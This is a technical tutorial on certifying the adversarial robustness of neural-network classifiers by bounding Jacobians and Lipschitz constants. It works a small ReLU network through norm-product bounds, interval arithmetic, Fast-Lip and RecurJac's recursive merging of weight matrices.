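# Certifying Neural Network Robustness with Jacobian Bounds, and the Problem of Composed Networks

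## How can a bound on derivatives prove that a prediction will not change?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. Robustness certification means proving that no small change to a given input can alter the label a given network returns. Some methods do this by bounding the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. If these derivatives are small throughout a region around the image, then a small change to the image within that region changes the scores only slightly, and the label stays the same if its score was far enough above the others.

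### Networks, scores and small changes

The networks concerned here alternate two operations. An affine map multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. The most common one, ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so σ(z) = max(0, z). Another, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. For a network of n layers the whole computation reads

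h₀ = x,  zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  hᵢ = σ(zᵢ),  f(x) = zₙ,

with no activation after the last layer. The numbers in zᵢ are the pre-activations of layer i. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme, because a convolution is also a linear map.

The output f(x) contains one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The margin over a rival class j, written mⱼ(x), is the score of the predicted class minus the score of class j. The predicted class does not change as long as every margin stays above zero.

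A network with a single input is small enough to work through by hand:

- Layer 1 has weights W₁ = (2, −1)ᵀ and biases (2, 1), followed by ReLU.
- Layer 2 has a 2×2 weight matrix W₂ filled with ones and biases (−3, 0), followed by ReLU.
- Layer 3 has weights W₃ = (1, 1) and bias −2.4. Its one output is the margin between two classes.

At x = 0, the first layer's pre-activations are (2, 1), and ReLU leaves both unchanged. The second layer's pre-activations are (2 + 1 − 3, 2 + 1 + 0) = (0, 3). The output, which is the margin, is 0 + 3 − 2.4 = 0.6.

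Whether a change is small depends on how we measure distance. The ℓ2 distance between two inputs is the straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image with 256 brightness levels, an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 means that no pixel changes by more than two levels. When there is only one input, as in the small network, the two distances are equal.

Interest in the problem grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported a search for the smallest perturbation that would make an image classifier err. For every network and every sample tried, the search found one that was hard to see. The paper named the resulting inputs adversarial examples. Its experiments on handwritten digits also show why accuracy under random perturbations is poor evidence of robustness. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation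 of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

A search that finds an adversarial example gives an upper limit on the distance from the input to the nearest point where the label changes. If the search finds nothing, that does not prove there is no adversarial example nearby, because a better search might find one. A certificate gives a lower limit on this distance, called the certified radius, within which the prediction provably does not change.

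The two main alternatives to derivative bounds are complete verification and randomised smoothing. Given enough time, complete verification determines whether any perturbation of a given size changes the label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on which the winning tool ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 such questions and left 2,994 unresolved. Randomised smoothing scales to much larger networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. However, it certifies a new classifier that takes a majority vote over the original network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

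### From the Jacobian to a Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian J(x) of a network at a point x is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. With K outputs and d inputs, it has K rows and d columns. To first order, a tiny change v in the input changes the output by J(x)v.

The induced norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix J can stretch a vector, or the largest value of ‖Jv‖/‖v‖. With the ℓ∞ norm on both input and output, it equals the largest sum of absolute values along a row. For a matrix with the single row (3, −4), that sum is 3 + 4 = 7. Raising the first input by 1 and lowering the second by 1 moves the output by 7, and no other change of the same ℓ∞ size moves it further. With the ℓ2 norm on both, the induced norm is the matrix's largest singular value.

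A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for input changes of any size, whereas the Jacobian describes the effect of infinitesimal ones. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f on a region if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v in that region. It is global if the region is the entire input space and local if the region is smaller, usually the ball B(x, R) of all points within distance R of x. Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, so the aim is to find the smallest L possible.

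The largest Jacobian norm over a ball is a local Lipschitz constant on that ball. To see this for a differentiable f, take two points u and v in the ball and walk from one to the other in a straight line. A ball is convex, so the walk never leaves it. The total change in f is the sum of the changes along the way,

f(v) − f(u) = ∫₀¹ J(u + t(v − u)) (v − u) dt,

and at each moment the integrand has length at most max‖J‖ · ‖v − u‖. The total therefore obeys the same limit. No smaller number would do either, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, record in their survey: on a convex domain the largest gradient norm is exactly the best Lipschitz constant.

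ReLU breaks the assumption of differentiability, because its graph has a kink at zero. The small network has such a kink at exactly the point of interest. For x between −1 and 1 both first-layer neurons are positive and their outputs add up to 3 + x, so the second layer's pre-activations are x and 3 + x, and the margin is

m(x) = 0.6 + x + max(0, x).

Its slope is 1 to the left of zero and 2 to the right. At zero it has no derivative.

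The standard fix is the Clarke Jacobian, which is a set of matrices rather than a single matrix. At x, it contains the limits of the Jacobians along all sequences of differentiable points that converge to x, together with all weighted averages of those limits (their convex hull). For ReLU, it is {0} at negative numbers, {1} at positive numbers and the interval [0, 1] at zero. For the small network at x = 0, it is [1, 2]. Where a function is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

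With this definition, the link to Lipschitz constants still holds. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the best local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobians over the region, for functions with one or several outputs. The kinks do not raise this maximum. As *LipBaB* (2021) points out, a norm is convex, so its maximum over the filled-in set lies at an extreme point, and the extreme points come from Jacobians at nearby points where the function is differentiable. In the small network, the largest element of [1, 2] is 2, the slope on the right.

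ReLU's kink at zero can make software that computes derivatives by the chain rule return a wrong value. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ is ReLU. This function equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets ReLU's derivative there to 0. If each ReLU contributes the full interval [0, 1] instead, the chain rule gives the interval [0, 2], which is wider than necessary but contains the true derivative. A bound that always contains the true value is called sound, however loose it is, and a proof requires a sound bound.

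### The certificate

Suppose now that Lⱼ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin function mⱼ on the ball B(x, R). Let δ be a perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ R, so that x + δ is still in the ball. The margin can fall by at most Lⱼ‖δ‖:

mⱼ(x + δ) ≥ mⱼ(x) − Lⱼ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The label survives if this holds for every rival class at once, so the prediction is the same for all perturbations with

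‖δ‖ < min{ R, minⱼ mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ }.

The result goes back to *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which proves it for continuously differentiable classifiers. The denominator there is the largest norm of the gradient of mⱼ over the ball. If the perturbation is measured in the ℓp norm, the gradient is measured in the dual norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the row sum from before. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), which introduced a recursive algorithm for bounding Jacobians, states the certificate with a Lipschitz constant in the denominator, a form that also covers ReLU networks.

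The certificate is false without the R in the formula, because the constant Lⱼ describes the margin only inside the ball of radius R. Suppose the margin is 1, stays constant out to distance 0.1, and then drops sharply. On the ball of radius 0.1 the Lipschitz constant is zero, so margin divided by L is infinite, but the calculation establishes only that the label holds out to 0.1. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats this case separately in its proof of the same theorem. If the gradient is zero on the whole ball, the network is constant there, and the guarantee extends only to R.

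The certified radius also depends on the choice of R. Enlarging the ball can raise L but never lower it, while shrinking the ball limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed R. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the largest certified radius over all R. In the small network, the best local constant on the ball of radius 0.5 is 2, which certifies a radius of min{0.5, 0.6/2} = 0.3. Reducing R to 0.2 would certify only 0.2. Increasing R to 2 would include points beyond x = 1, where the first layer's second neuron switches off and the slope rises to 4, so the certified radius would fall to 0.15.

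The constant L bounds how fast the margin, the difference between two scores, can change, not how fast each score can change separately. Adding the two scores' constants also gives a valid bound, by the triangle inequality, but that bound is loose when the scores rise and fall together, because each can have a large slope while their difference barely changes. If only a constant L for the whole vector of scores is available, with inputs and scores both measured in ℓp, the certified radius is the smallest margin divided by L · 2^(1/q) (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). The extra factor is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

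For a linear classifier, the gradient of the margin is the same everywhere, and Hein and Andriushchenko note that their bound then equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a curved or kinked margin, the bound is smaller than that distance even with the best possible L. The small network's margin reaches zero at x = −0.6, twice as far away as the 0.3 that the best constant on the ball of radius 0.5 can certify. That constant is 2, the steeper slope, which occurs only on the right, where the margin grows.

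### Multiplying the layers

The remaining difficulty is finding L. Sampling pairs of points and recording the steepest change between them can miss the steepest place, and an L that is too small gives a radius that is too large. Computing L exactly does not scale. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate it well for every ReLU network. Practical methods therefore look for an upper bound on L.

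The oldest of them multiplies one number per layer. If one function stretches distances by at most k₁ and a second by at most k₂, then applying them in sequence stretches distances by at most k₁k₂. An affine map stretches by at most ‖W‖, and its bias plays no part, since it cancels when two outputs are subtracted. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1. The constant for tanh is also 1. A global Lipschitz constant for the network is therefore

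L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

Szegedy and colleagues derived this product for the ℓ2 norm in the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives it for a general ℓp norm, with the row-sum formula for ℓ∞.

In the small network, W₁, W₂ and W₃ each have an ℓ∞ norm of 2. The rows of W₁ are 2 and −1, each row of W₂ is (1, 1), and the single row of W₃ sums to 2. The product of the norms is 8, so with R = 0.5 the certified radius is min{0.5, 0.6/8} = 0.075. This radius is valid, but it is a quarter of the radius that the best local constant gives and an eighth of the true distance.

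Most of the bound's looseness comes from the second layer. When x rises by 1, the first layer's outputs change by 2 and −1. The norm of W₁ keeps only the larger size, 2, and drops the fact that the outputs move in opposite directions. The norm of W₂ then gives the stretch for the worst possible input change, in which both coordinates move by 2 in the same direction and each second-layer pre-activation shifts by 4. The actual shift is 2 − 1 = 1. The product of the norms also doesn't reflect that one second-layer neuron is off when x is below zero. The product is 8 for any input x and any R, while the network's slope is never steeper than 4.

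Each layer adds its own factor of this kind, so the problem compounds with depth. Szegedy and colleagues list ℓ2 bounds for the eight weight layers of the image classifier AlexNet. The bounds range from only 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 790,000. If the real constant were that large, a margin of 10 would certify an ℓ2 radius of about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues note that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not imply that they exist. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, describe the products as typically vacuous.

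Even the best global Lipschitz constant is likely to overstate how quickly a network's output changes near many inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. Its global constant reflects the sharp transitions, but a local constant computed around an input in a flat region can be small. In their experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

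### Intervals and the dependency problem

A local bound has to use the fact that x stays in the ball. One way is to replace every number in the computation by an interval that contains all the values it could take. Interval arithmetic supplies the rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.

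If x is in the first interval and y is in the second, the result of the real operation is always in the resulting interval. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (Daumas, Lester and Muñoz, 2007) calls this the inclusion property, and uses a theorem prover to check these rules for use in aerospace software. The property also holds for whole expressions, so if every input lies in its interval, the final interval contains the true result.

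In the small network, with x in [−0.5, 0.5], the first layer's pre-activations 2 + 2x and 1 − x lie in [1, 3] and [0.5, 1.5]. Proven ranges like these are called pre-activation bounds. Both intervals are positive, so both ReLUs are on throughout the ball and their derivatives are exactly 1, which can't be deduced from the norms of the weight matrices alone.

The expression x − x shows the weakness of the method. For x in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], although x − x is always zero. The rule treats the two intervals as separate quantities, so it allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0. Intervals become too wide whenever a computation treats quantities that vary together as independent. This is called the dependency problem, and it does not depend on where the interval lies. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables*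 (2022) uses x in [1, 2] and gets the same [−1, 1].

One old remedy is to rewrite the expression so that each variable appears once. Daumas and colleagues consider 2x − x on [0, 1], where the rules give [−1, 2]; simplifying it to x gives the correct [0, 1]. Another old remedy is to cut the interval into pieces and take the union of the results. Cutting [0, 1] in half narrows the range for 2x − x to [−1/2, 3/2], and finer cuts narrow it further. Splitting works well with one variable, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so halving the range of each one produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

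Rewriting is no easier in a network, where every neuron in one layer typically feeds every neuron in the next. The problem already appears in the second layer of the small network. Adding the intervals [1, 3] and [0.5, 1.5] gives [1.5, 4.5] for the sum of the first layer's outputs. The true sum is (2 + 2x) + (1 − x) = 3 + x, which stays within [2.5, 3.5]. The computed interval is three times as wide as the true range because 2x and −x partly cancel, and interval addition does not account for this.

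The same problem affects derivatives. By the chain rule, each entry of the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each path from one input to one output. Many of those paths share neurons, so the same uncertain ReLU derivative appears in many terms, often with opposite signs.

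## How does the recursive method bound the Jacobian?

RecurJac computes lower and upper bounds on every entry of a network's Jacobian that hold throughout a ball around the input. Zhang and colleagues designed it to reduce the dependency problem in networks with several layers. Like the chain rule, it multiplies weights and activation derivatives together, working from output to input. The activation derivatives vary over the ball, so each one enters as a range. Where the signs show which end of a range gives the extreme value, RecurJac replaces the range with that number and multiplies the weight matrices on either side of it into one. Weights of opposite sign then cancel exactly, before any interval arithmetic.

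### Where the uncertainty lies

The Jacobian of an affine layer is its weight matrix. The Jacobian of an activation layer is a diagonal matrix, because each output of the layer depends on one input only. By the chain rule, a network of n layers therefore has the Jacobian

J(x) = Wₙ Σₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … W₂ Σ₁ W₁,

where Σᵢ is the diagonal matrix of the activation derivatives σ′(zᵢ) in layer i. (Zhang and colleagues write H for the number of layers.) The weight matrices are the same for every input. Only the Σ matrices change with x, so all the uncertainty about the Jacobian comes from them. In a ReLU network their diagonal entries act as switches, with 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for a neuron that is off.

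Take the small network from the previous section on the ball [−0.5, 0.5]. Both first-layer neurons are on throughout, and so is the second neuron of layer 2. The first neuron of layer 2 has pre-activation x, so its switch t is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The product is

J = (1, 1) · diag(t, 1) · W₂ · diag(1, 1) · (2, −1)ᵀ = 1 + t,

which gives the slopes 1 and 2 found earlier.

Certification needs the derivatives of the margin rather than of the separate scores. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, obtain them by replacing the last weight matrix with a single row, the weights of the predicted class minus those of the rival class. The network then has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row. The computation runs once for each rival class. The explanation below assumes this single-output network.

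Trying every on/off combination of the uncertain ReLUs scales no better than computing the Lipschitz constant exactly, since 100 such ReLUs allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. RecurJac runs in polynomial time, but its bounds may be wider than necessary.

### Ranges for the activation derivatives

RecurJac starts from pre-activation bounds computed by another method. For example, Zhang and colleagues use CROWN, an algorithm from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018).

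CROWN encloses the graph of each activation function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose pre-activation z lies in [−1, 3], the upper line can be 0.75(z + 1), which passes through (−1, 0) and (3, 3), and the lower line can be z. To bound a pre-activation in a later layer, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and replaces each activation with one of its lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. It repeats this substitution layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the input, c·x + d. Over an ℓp ball of radius R around x₀, the maximum of this function is c·x₀ + d + R‖c‖q, where ‖·‖q is the dual norm. Each layer's lines depend on its pre-activation bounds, so CROWN works through the layers in order.

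In the small network, both first-layer ReLUs are on, so their bounding lines coincide with the activations. CROWN therefore keeps the cancellation that interval arithmetic missed and gives the exact ranges of the second layer's pre-activations, [−0.5, 0.5] and [2.5, 3.5]. Any sound method can supply pre-activation bounds, but tighter bounds leave fewer switches uncertain.

The next step turns each pre-activation range into a range for the derivative. For ReLU there are three cases:

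- If the whole range is positive, the derivative is 1.
- If the whole range is negative, the derivative is 0.
- If the range contains both signs, the derivative lies in [0, 1].

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of turning them into zero, has α in place of 0.

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has the derivative σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 1/4 when z = 0 and falls symmetrically on both sides. If the pre-activation range contains zero, the largest derivative is 1/4, and the smallest occurs at whichever end of the range is farther from zero. For z in [−0.5, 2], the derivative lies between 0.105 and 0.25. If the range is on one side of zero, its two ends give the two limits, so for z in [1, 3] the derivative lies between 0.045 and 0.197. The same reasoning works for tanh and arctan. ReLU has a constant derivative on any interval that lies on one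 side of zero, but the derivatives of these smooth functions vary over every interval, so every neuron contributes some uncertainty.

### Starting from the last two layers

Let Yᵢ be the row of derivatives of the output with respect to hᵢ₋₁, the numbers that enter layer i. The last of these rows, Yₙ, is just Wₙ, and the first, Y₁, is the Jacobian. Each row follows from the one after it:

Yᵢ = Yᵢ₊₁ Σᵢ Wᵢ.

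RecurJac computes limits for Yₙ₋₁, then for Yₙ₋₂, and so on back to Y₁.

The row Yₙ₋₁ = Wₙ Σₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ involves the last two weight matrices and one set of uncertain derivatives. Its entry k is

v₁d₁w₁ₖ + v₂d₂w₂ₖ + …,

where vᵣ is the last layer's weight on neuron r, wᵣₖ is an entry of Wₙ₋₁, and dᵣ is the activation derivative of neuron r, somewhere in the range [aᵣ, bᵣ]. Each dᵣ appears in only one term. The upper limit therefore takes bᵣ wherever the product vᵣwᵣₖ is positive and aᵣ wherever it is negative, and the lower limit does the reverse. These limits are the best possible if the derivatives can vary independently within their ranges.

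In the small network, both entries of Y₂ are 1·t·1 + 1·1·1 = 1 + t, with t in [0, 1], so both have the range [1, 2].

### Continuing with plain intervals: Fast-Lip

The simplest way to continue is to treat the range of each entry of Yᵢ₊₁ as an interval, multiply it by the interval for the activation derivative and by the weight, and add the terms. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip, the predecessor of RecurJac, does this for ReLU networks. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes Fast-Lip's gradient computation as interval arithmetic combined with the chain rule.

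Fast-Lip classifies each layer's ReLUs as always on, always off or uncertain. With two layers, the neurons that are always on contribute a fixed number to each derivative. An uncertain neuron adds its weight product to the upper limit if the product is positive and to the lower limit if it is negative. This is the calculation above for the last two layers, restricted to ReLU. With three or more layers, Fast-Lip uses the resulting intervals in the next product and repeats the step.

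For the small network, the remaining step is

J = Y₂ Σ₁ W₁ = 2y₁ − y₂,

with y₁ and y₂ both in [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 2·1 − 2 = 0 and an upper limit of 2·2 − 1 = 3. A derivative range of [0, 3] means a local Lipschitz constant of 3, so the certified radius is 0.6/3 = 0.2. That is better than the 0.075 from the product of the norms, but less than the 0.3 that the true slopes allow.

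The loss is an example of the dependency problem. The entries y₁ and y₂ both equal 1 + t, so they are always equal. The lower limit of 0 requires y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 2, so the same neuron would have to be off and on at once.

Fast-Lip can also multiply from the input towards the output. In the small network, this order would multiply W₂ and W₁ first and give the exact answer, because the switches between them are certain. Weng and colleagues recommend starting at the output because a classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs, which keeps the intermediate matrices smaller. In deeper networks with uncertain neurons in many layers, both orders compute intervals from other intervals. Zhang and colleagues write that Fast-Lip gives useful certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers.

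### Merging the weight matrices

RecurJac avoids part of this loss by using the sign of an entry of Yᵢ₊₁ without replacing the entry by an interval. Entry k of Yᵢ is the sum

y₁d₁w₁ₖ + y₂d₂w₂ₖ + …,

where yᵣ is an entry of Yᵢ₊₁ and wᵣₖ an entry of Wᵢ. Suppose that yᵣ lies in [1, 2]. Its value is uncertain, but it is certainly positive. If wᵣₖ is also positive, the term yᵣdᵣwᵣₖ is largest when dᵣ is at its upper end bᵣ, whatever the value of yᵣ. If wᵣₖ is negative, the term is largest when dᵣ is at its lower end aᵣ. In both cases RecurJac can put a fixed number cᵣₖ in place of dᵣ and still have a valid upper limit. For the lower limit it chooses the opposite ends. If yᵣ is certainly negative, the choices swap.

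The term has now become yᵣcᵣₖwᵣₖ, with yᵣ as its only uncertain factor. But yᵣ is itself an entry of the product Yᵢ₊₂ Σᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ₊₁. If every yᵣ has a definite sign, substituting this product turns the whole sum into entry k of

Yᵢ₊₂ Σᵢ₊₁ Ŵ,

where column k of Ŵ is Wᵢ₊₁ multiplied by the column (c₁ₖw₁ₖ, c₂ₖw₂ₖ, …)ᵀ. The matrix Ŵ merges two layers of weights into one. The new product has the same form as the formula for Yᵢ₊₁, except that Ŵ takes the place of Wᵢ₊₁. It describes the derivatives of a network with one layer fewer, and RecurJac can apply the same step to that shallower network. The recursion continues until it reaches the last weight matrix.

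In the small network, both entries of Y₂ lie in [1, 2], so both are positive. The first-layer derivatives are exactly 1, so the upper and the lower limit use the same merged matrix:

W₂W₁ = (2 − 1, 2 − 1)ᵀ = (1, 1)ᵀ.

The opposite weights 2 and −1 have now cancelled, leaving the two-layer product W₃ Σ₂ (1, 1)ᵀ = t + 1, whose exact range is [1, 2]. The Lipschitz constant falls from 3 to 2, and the certified radius rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

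Every first-layer switch was certain in that calculation. Moving the ball to [−0.5, 1.5] makes one uncertain, because the first layer's second neuron, with pre-activation 1 − x, turns off at x = 1. Its derivative d₂ now lies in [0, 1]. The entries of Y₂ still lie in [1, 2], and the derivative of the network is 2y₁ − d₂y₂.

- For the lower limit, RecurJac sets d₂ = 1. The merged matrix is (1, 1)ᵀ, and the limit is the smallest value of t + 1, which is 1.
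- For the upper limit, it sets d₂ = 0. The merged matrix is (2, 2)ᵀ, and the limit is the largest value of 2t + 2, which is 4.

The slopes on this ball are 1, 2 and 4, so the range [1, 4] is again exact. Plain intervals in the same order give [0, 4]. Both ranges give a Lipschitz constant of 4, but only [1, 4] proves that the slope is never zero. Zhang and colleagues also use their limits to show that a region contains no stationary point.

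### Entries that can have either sign

Merging fails where yᵣ can be negative or positive, because the end of dᵣ's range that gives the extreme value then depends on the sign of yᵣ. For these neurons, RecurJac uses intervals instead. If yᵣ lies in [p, q] with p < 0 < q, the term yᵣdᵣwᵣₖ lies between bᵣpwᵣₖ and bᵣqwᵣₖ. Both bounds use the largest possible derivative, bᵣ, because a larger derivative widens the term's range in both directions.

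RecurJac's bound becomes loose if we change the small network's last-layer weights from (1, 1) to (2, −1) and return to the ball [−0.5, 0.5]. Both entries of Y₂ are now 2t − 1, which ranges over [−1, 1]. The true derivative is again their common value, because 2y − y = y, so it also lies in [−1, 1]. But RecurJac cannot assign the entries a sign, so it computes 2·[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] and returns [−3, 3], the same bound as plain interval arithmetic.

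Merging would have been valid in this example because both first-layer derivatives are exactly 1, so there is no range from which to choose an endpoint. Shi and colleagues, who recast RecurJac as a special case of linear bound propagation, point out that RecurJac uses intervals for entries of uncertain sign even when the activation derivative is fixed. The only exception is the step for the last two layers, where the entries are weights and so always have a definite sign.

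A layer usually contains neurons of both kinds, so RecurJac splits the sum for each entry into two parts. It bounds the terms of uncertain sign with intervals and the other terms by merging and recursion, then adds the results.

### The algorithm

The routine LOWER below returns lower bounds on the entries of Yᵢ₊₁ Σᵢ M, where M is either the weight matrix of layer i or a merged matrix that replaces it. LOWER also gives the upper bounds, because the largest value of a quantity is minus the smallest value of its negative.

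```
LOWER(M, i):
    if i = n: return M
    total = 0;  merged = 0
    for each neuron r of layer i and each column k of M:
        [a, b] = derivative range of neuron r
        [p, q] = stored range of entry r of Yᵢ₊₁
        w = M[r, k]
        if p < 0 < q:                       # uncertain sign: interval
            total[k] += b · min(p·w, q·w)
        else:                               # definite sign: merge
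            c = a if (p + q)·w ≥ 0, otherwise b
            merged[:, k] += c · w · (column r of Wᵢ₊₁)
    return total + LOWER(merged, i + 1)

compute pre-activation bounds and derivative ranges
for i = n, n − 1, …, 1:
    range of Yᵢ = [ LOWER(Wᵢ, i), −LOWER(−Wᵢ, i) ]
```

The final pass of the loop gives the range of Y₁, the Jacobian. The passes must run in order because each call of LOWER looks up the signs of rows that earlier passes have bounded. In this form, the last two layers need no separate rule. When i = n − 1, the stored range of each entry of Yₙ is a single weight, so every sign is definite and one merge finishes the calculation. Zhang and colleagues observe the same of their formulas.

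Fast-Lip performs one step for each layer, while RecurJac performs a chain of merges from each layer up to the output. According to Zhang and colleagues, RecurJac requires at most n times as much computation as Fast-Lip, where n is the depth of the network.

Even where every merge succeeds, the result can be wider than the true range, because the algorithm lets each activation derivative vary independently within its own range. In the small network with R = 2, RecurJac returns [−2, 4], while the true slopes on [−2, 2] run from −1 to 4. A slope of −2 would require the first neuron in layer 1 to be off while the first neuron in layer 2 is on. RecurJac allows this combination, but it occurs only when x < −2, outside the ball.

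### Starting from the input instead

RecurJac can also start at the first layer. Transposing the product for the Jacobian reverses the order of its factors:

J(x)ᵀ = W₁ᵀ Σ₁ W₂ᵀ … Σₙ₋₁ Wₙᵀ.

This has the same form as before, with the input in the role of the output, so the same algorithm applies. Its intermediate results are the derivatives of each layer with respect to the network's input.

Zhang and colleagues expected this forward version to be tighter, because pre-activation bounds loosen with depth and it uses the tight ones first. In their experiments it was usually slightly tighter. It does much better on the altered network with last weights (2, −1). There it begins with W₂Σ₁W₁, which is exactly (1, 1)ᵀ. Both entries are positive, so the next step can choose the end of t's range by sign, which gives the exact range [−1, 1] instead of [−3, 3].

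The forward version's drawback is that it needs a separate run for each network input, because the algorithm handles one output at a time and the inputs take the place of the outputs. Even a small image has hundreds of inputs, whereas the backward version can bound a margin, which is a single output, in one run. On a ten-layer network for colour images, Zhang and colleagues needed 10.5 seconds to compute one Lipschitz constant with the backward version and at least an hour with either of two forward versions. They prefer the backward version for classifiers.

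### From the Jacobian bound to a radius

The certificate needs a single number L, but RecurJac returns a range for each entry of the Jacobian. The direct way to get L is to replace each range with the larger absolute value of its two limits. This gives a matrix M of worst-case magnitudes, and for any ℓp norm, the induced norm ‖M‖ is a valid local Lipschitz constant.

The method treats all entries as if they could reach their worst cases at the same point. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer with two neurons. One neuron is uncertain and has weights (1, −1), the other is always on and has weights (1, 2), and the output adds the two. If s in [0, 1] is the uncertain neuron's switch, the Jacobian is the row (1 + s, 2 − s). Each entry can be as large as 2, so M is (2, 2). For ℓ∞ perturbations the norm is the row sum, which gives L = 4. But one entry falls by as much as the other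 rises, so their true sum is always 3.

For the ℓ∞ norm, RecurJac has an extra step that removes this loss. The absolute value of a Jacobian entry is the entry itself if it is certainly positive and minus the entry if it is certainly negative, so the sum of these absolute values is a sum and difference of Jacobian entries. RecurJac combines the columns of W₁ with the same signs into a single column ŵ, then runs the algorithm once more to find an upper bound for Y₂ Σ₁ ŵ. Entries of uncertain sign still contribute their worst cases from M. In the example, both entries are positive, so ŵ is the sum of the two columns, (1 − 1, 1 + 2)ᵀ = (0, 3)ᵀ. The uncertain neuron now has weight zero, and the bound is exactly 3. A margin of 1.2 would then certify an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 instead of 0.3, provided the bounds hold on a ball at least that large.

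A second refinement concerns the size of the ball. Dividing the margin by L assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate from the start, although the steep part may lie near the edge of the ball. Let L(t) be a Lipschitz constant of the margin on the ball of radius t. Zhang and colleagues prove that the output at distance r from the centre differs from the output at the centre by at most

∫₀ʳ L(t) dt.

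The label is therefore safe out to any radius r at which this integral is still below the margin.

The small network shows the difference at x = −0.2, where the margin is 0.4. L(t) is 1 up to a distance of 0.2, then rises to 2 because the ball includes positive values of x. The formula min{R, m/L} certifies a radius of 0.2 at best. A ball of radius 0.2 has L = 1 but limits the certificate to 0.2, and a larger ball has L = 2, which gives 0.4/2 = 0.2. The integral certifies a radius of 0.3, where it reaches the margin, since 0.2·1 + 0.1·2 = 0.4. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.4.

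In practice, RecurJac computes L(t) at a limited number of radii, 30 in the robustness experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Between neighbouring radii, they use the value of L(t) at the larger radius. L(t) never decreases as the ball grows, so the sum is never smaller than the integral and the certificate remains sound.

### Which networks meet the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues assume that a network alternates affine maps with activation functions that act on each number separately. Convolutions and average pooling count as affine maps, as does batch normalisation once training has fixed its constants. Each activation function must be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, with a derivative between 0 and some constant C. ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan all qualify. The conditions also apply to any function placed before the first layer, because its derivatives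 become another factor in the product.

Max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in a small patch of an image, violates the rule that activations act on each number separately. Zhang and colleagues rewrite it with ReLUs. For two numbers,

max(h₁, h₂) = σ(h₁ − h₂) + σ(h₂) − σ(−h₂).

The first term is the amount by which h₁ exceeds h₂, or zero if it doesn't, and the other two terms together equal h₂. With h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −1, the sum is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. The right-hand side is an affine map from two numbers to three, followed by a ReLU layer and a second affine map, so it has the required form. The maximum of four numbers is the maximum of two pairwise maxima, so pooling over n numbers takes a number of extra layers proportional to log n.

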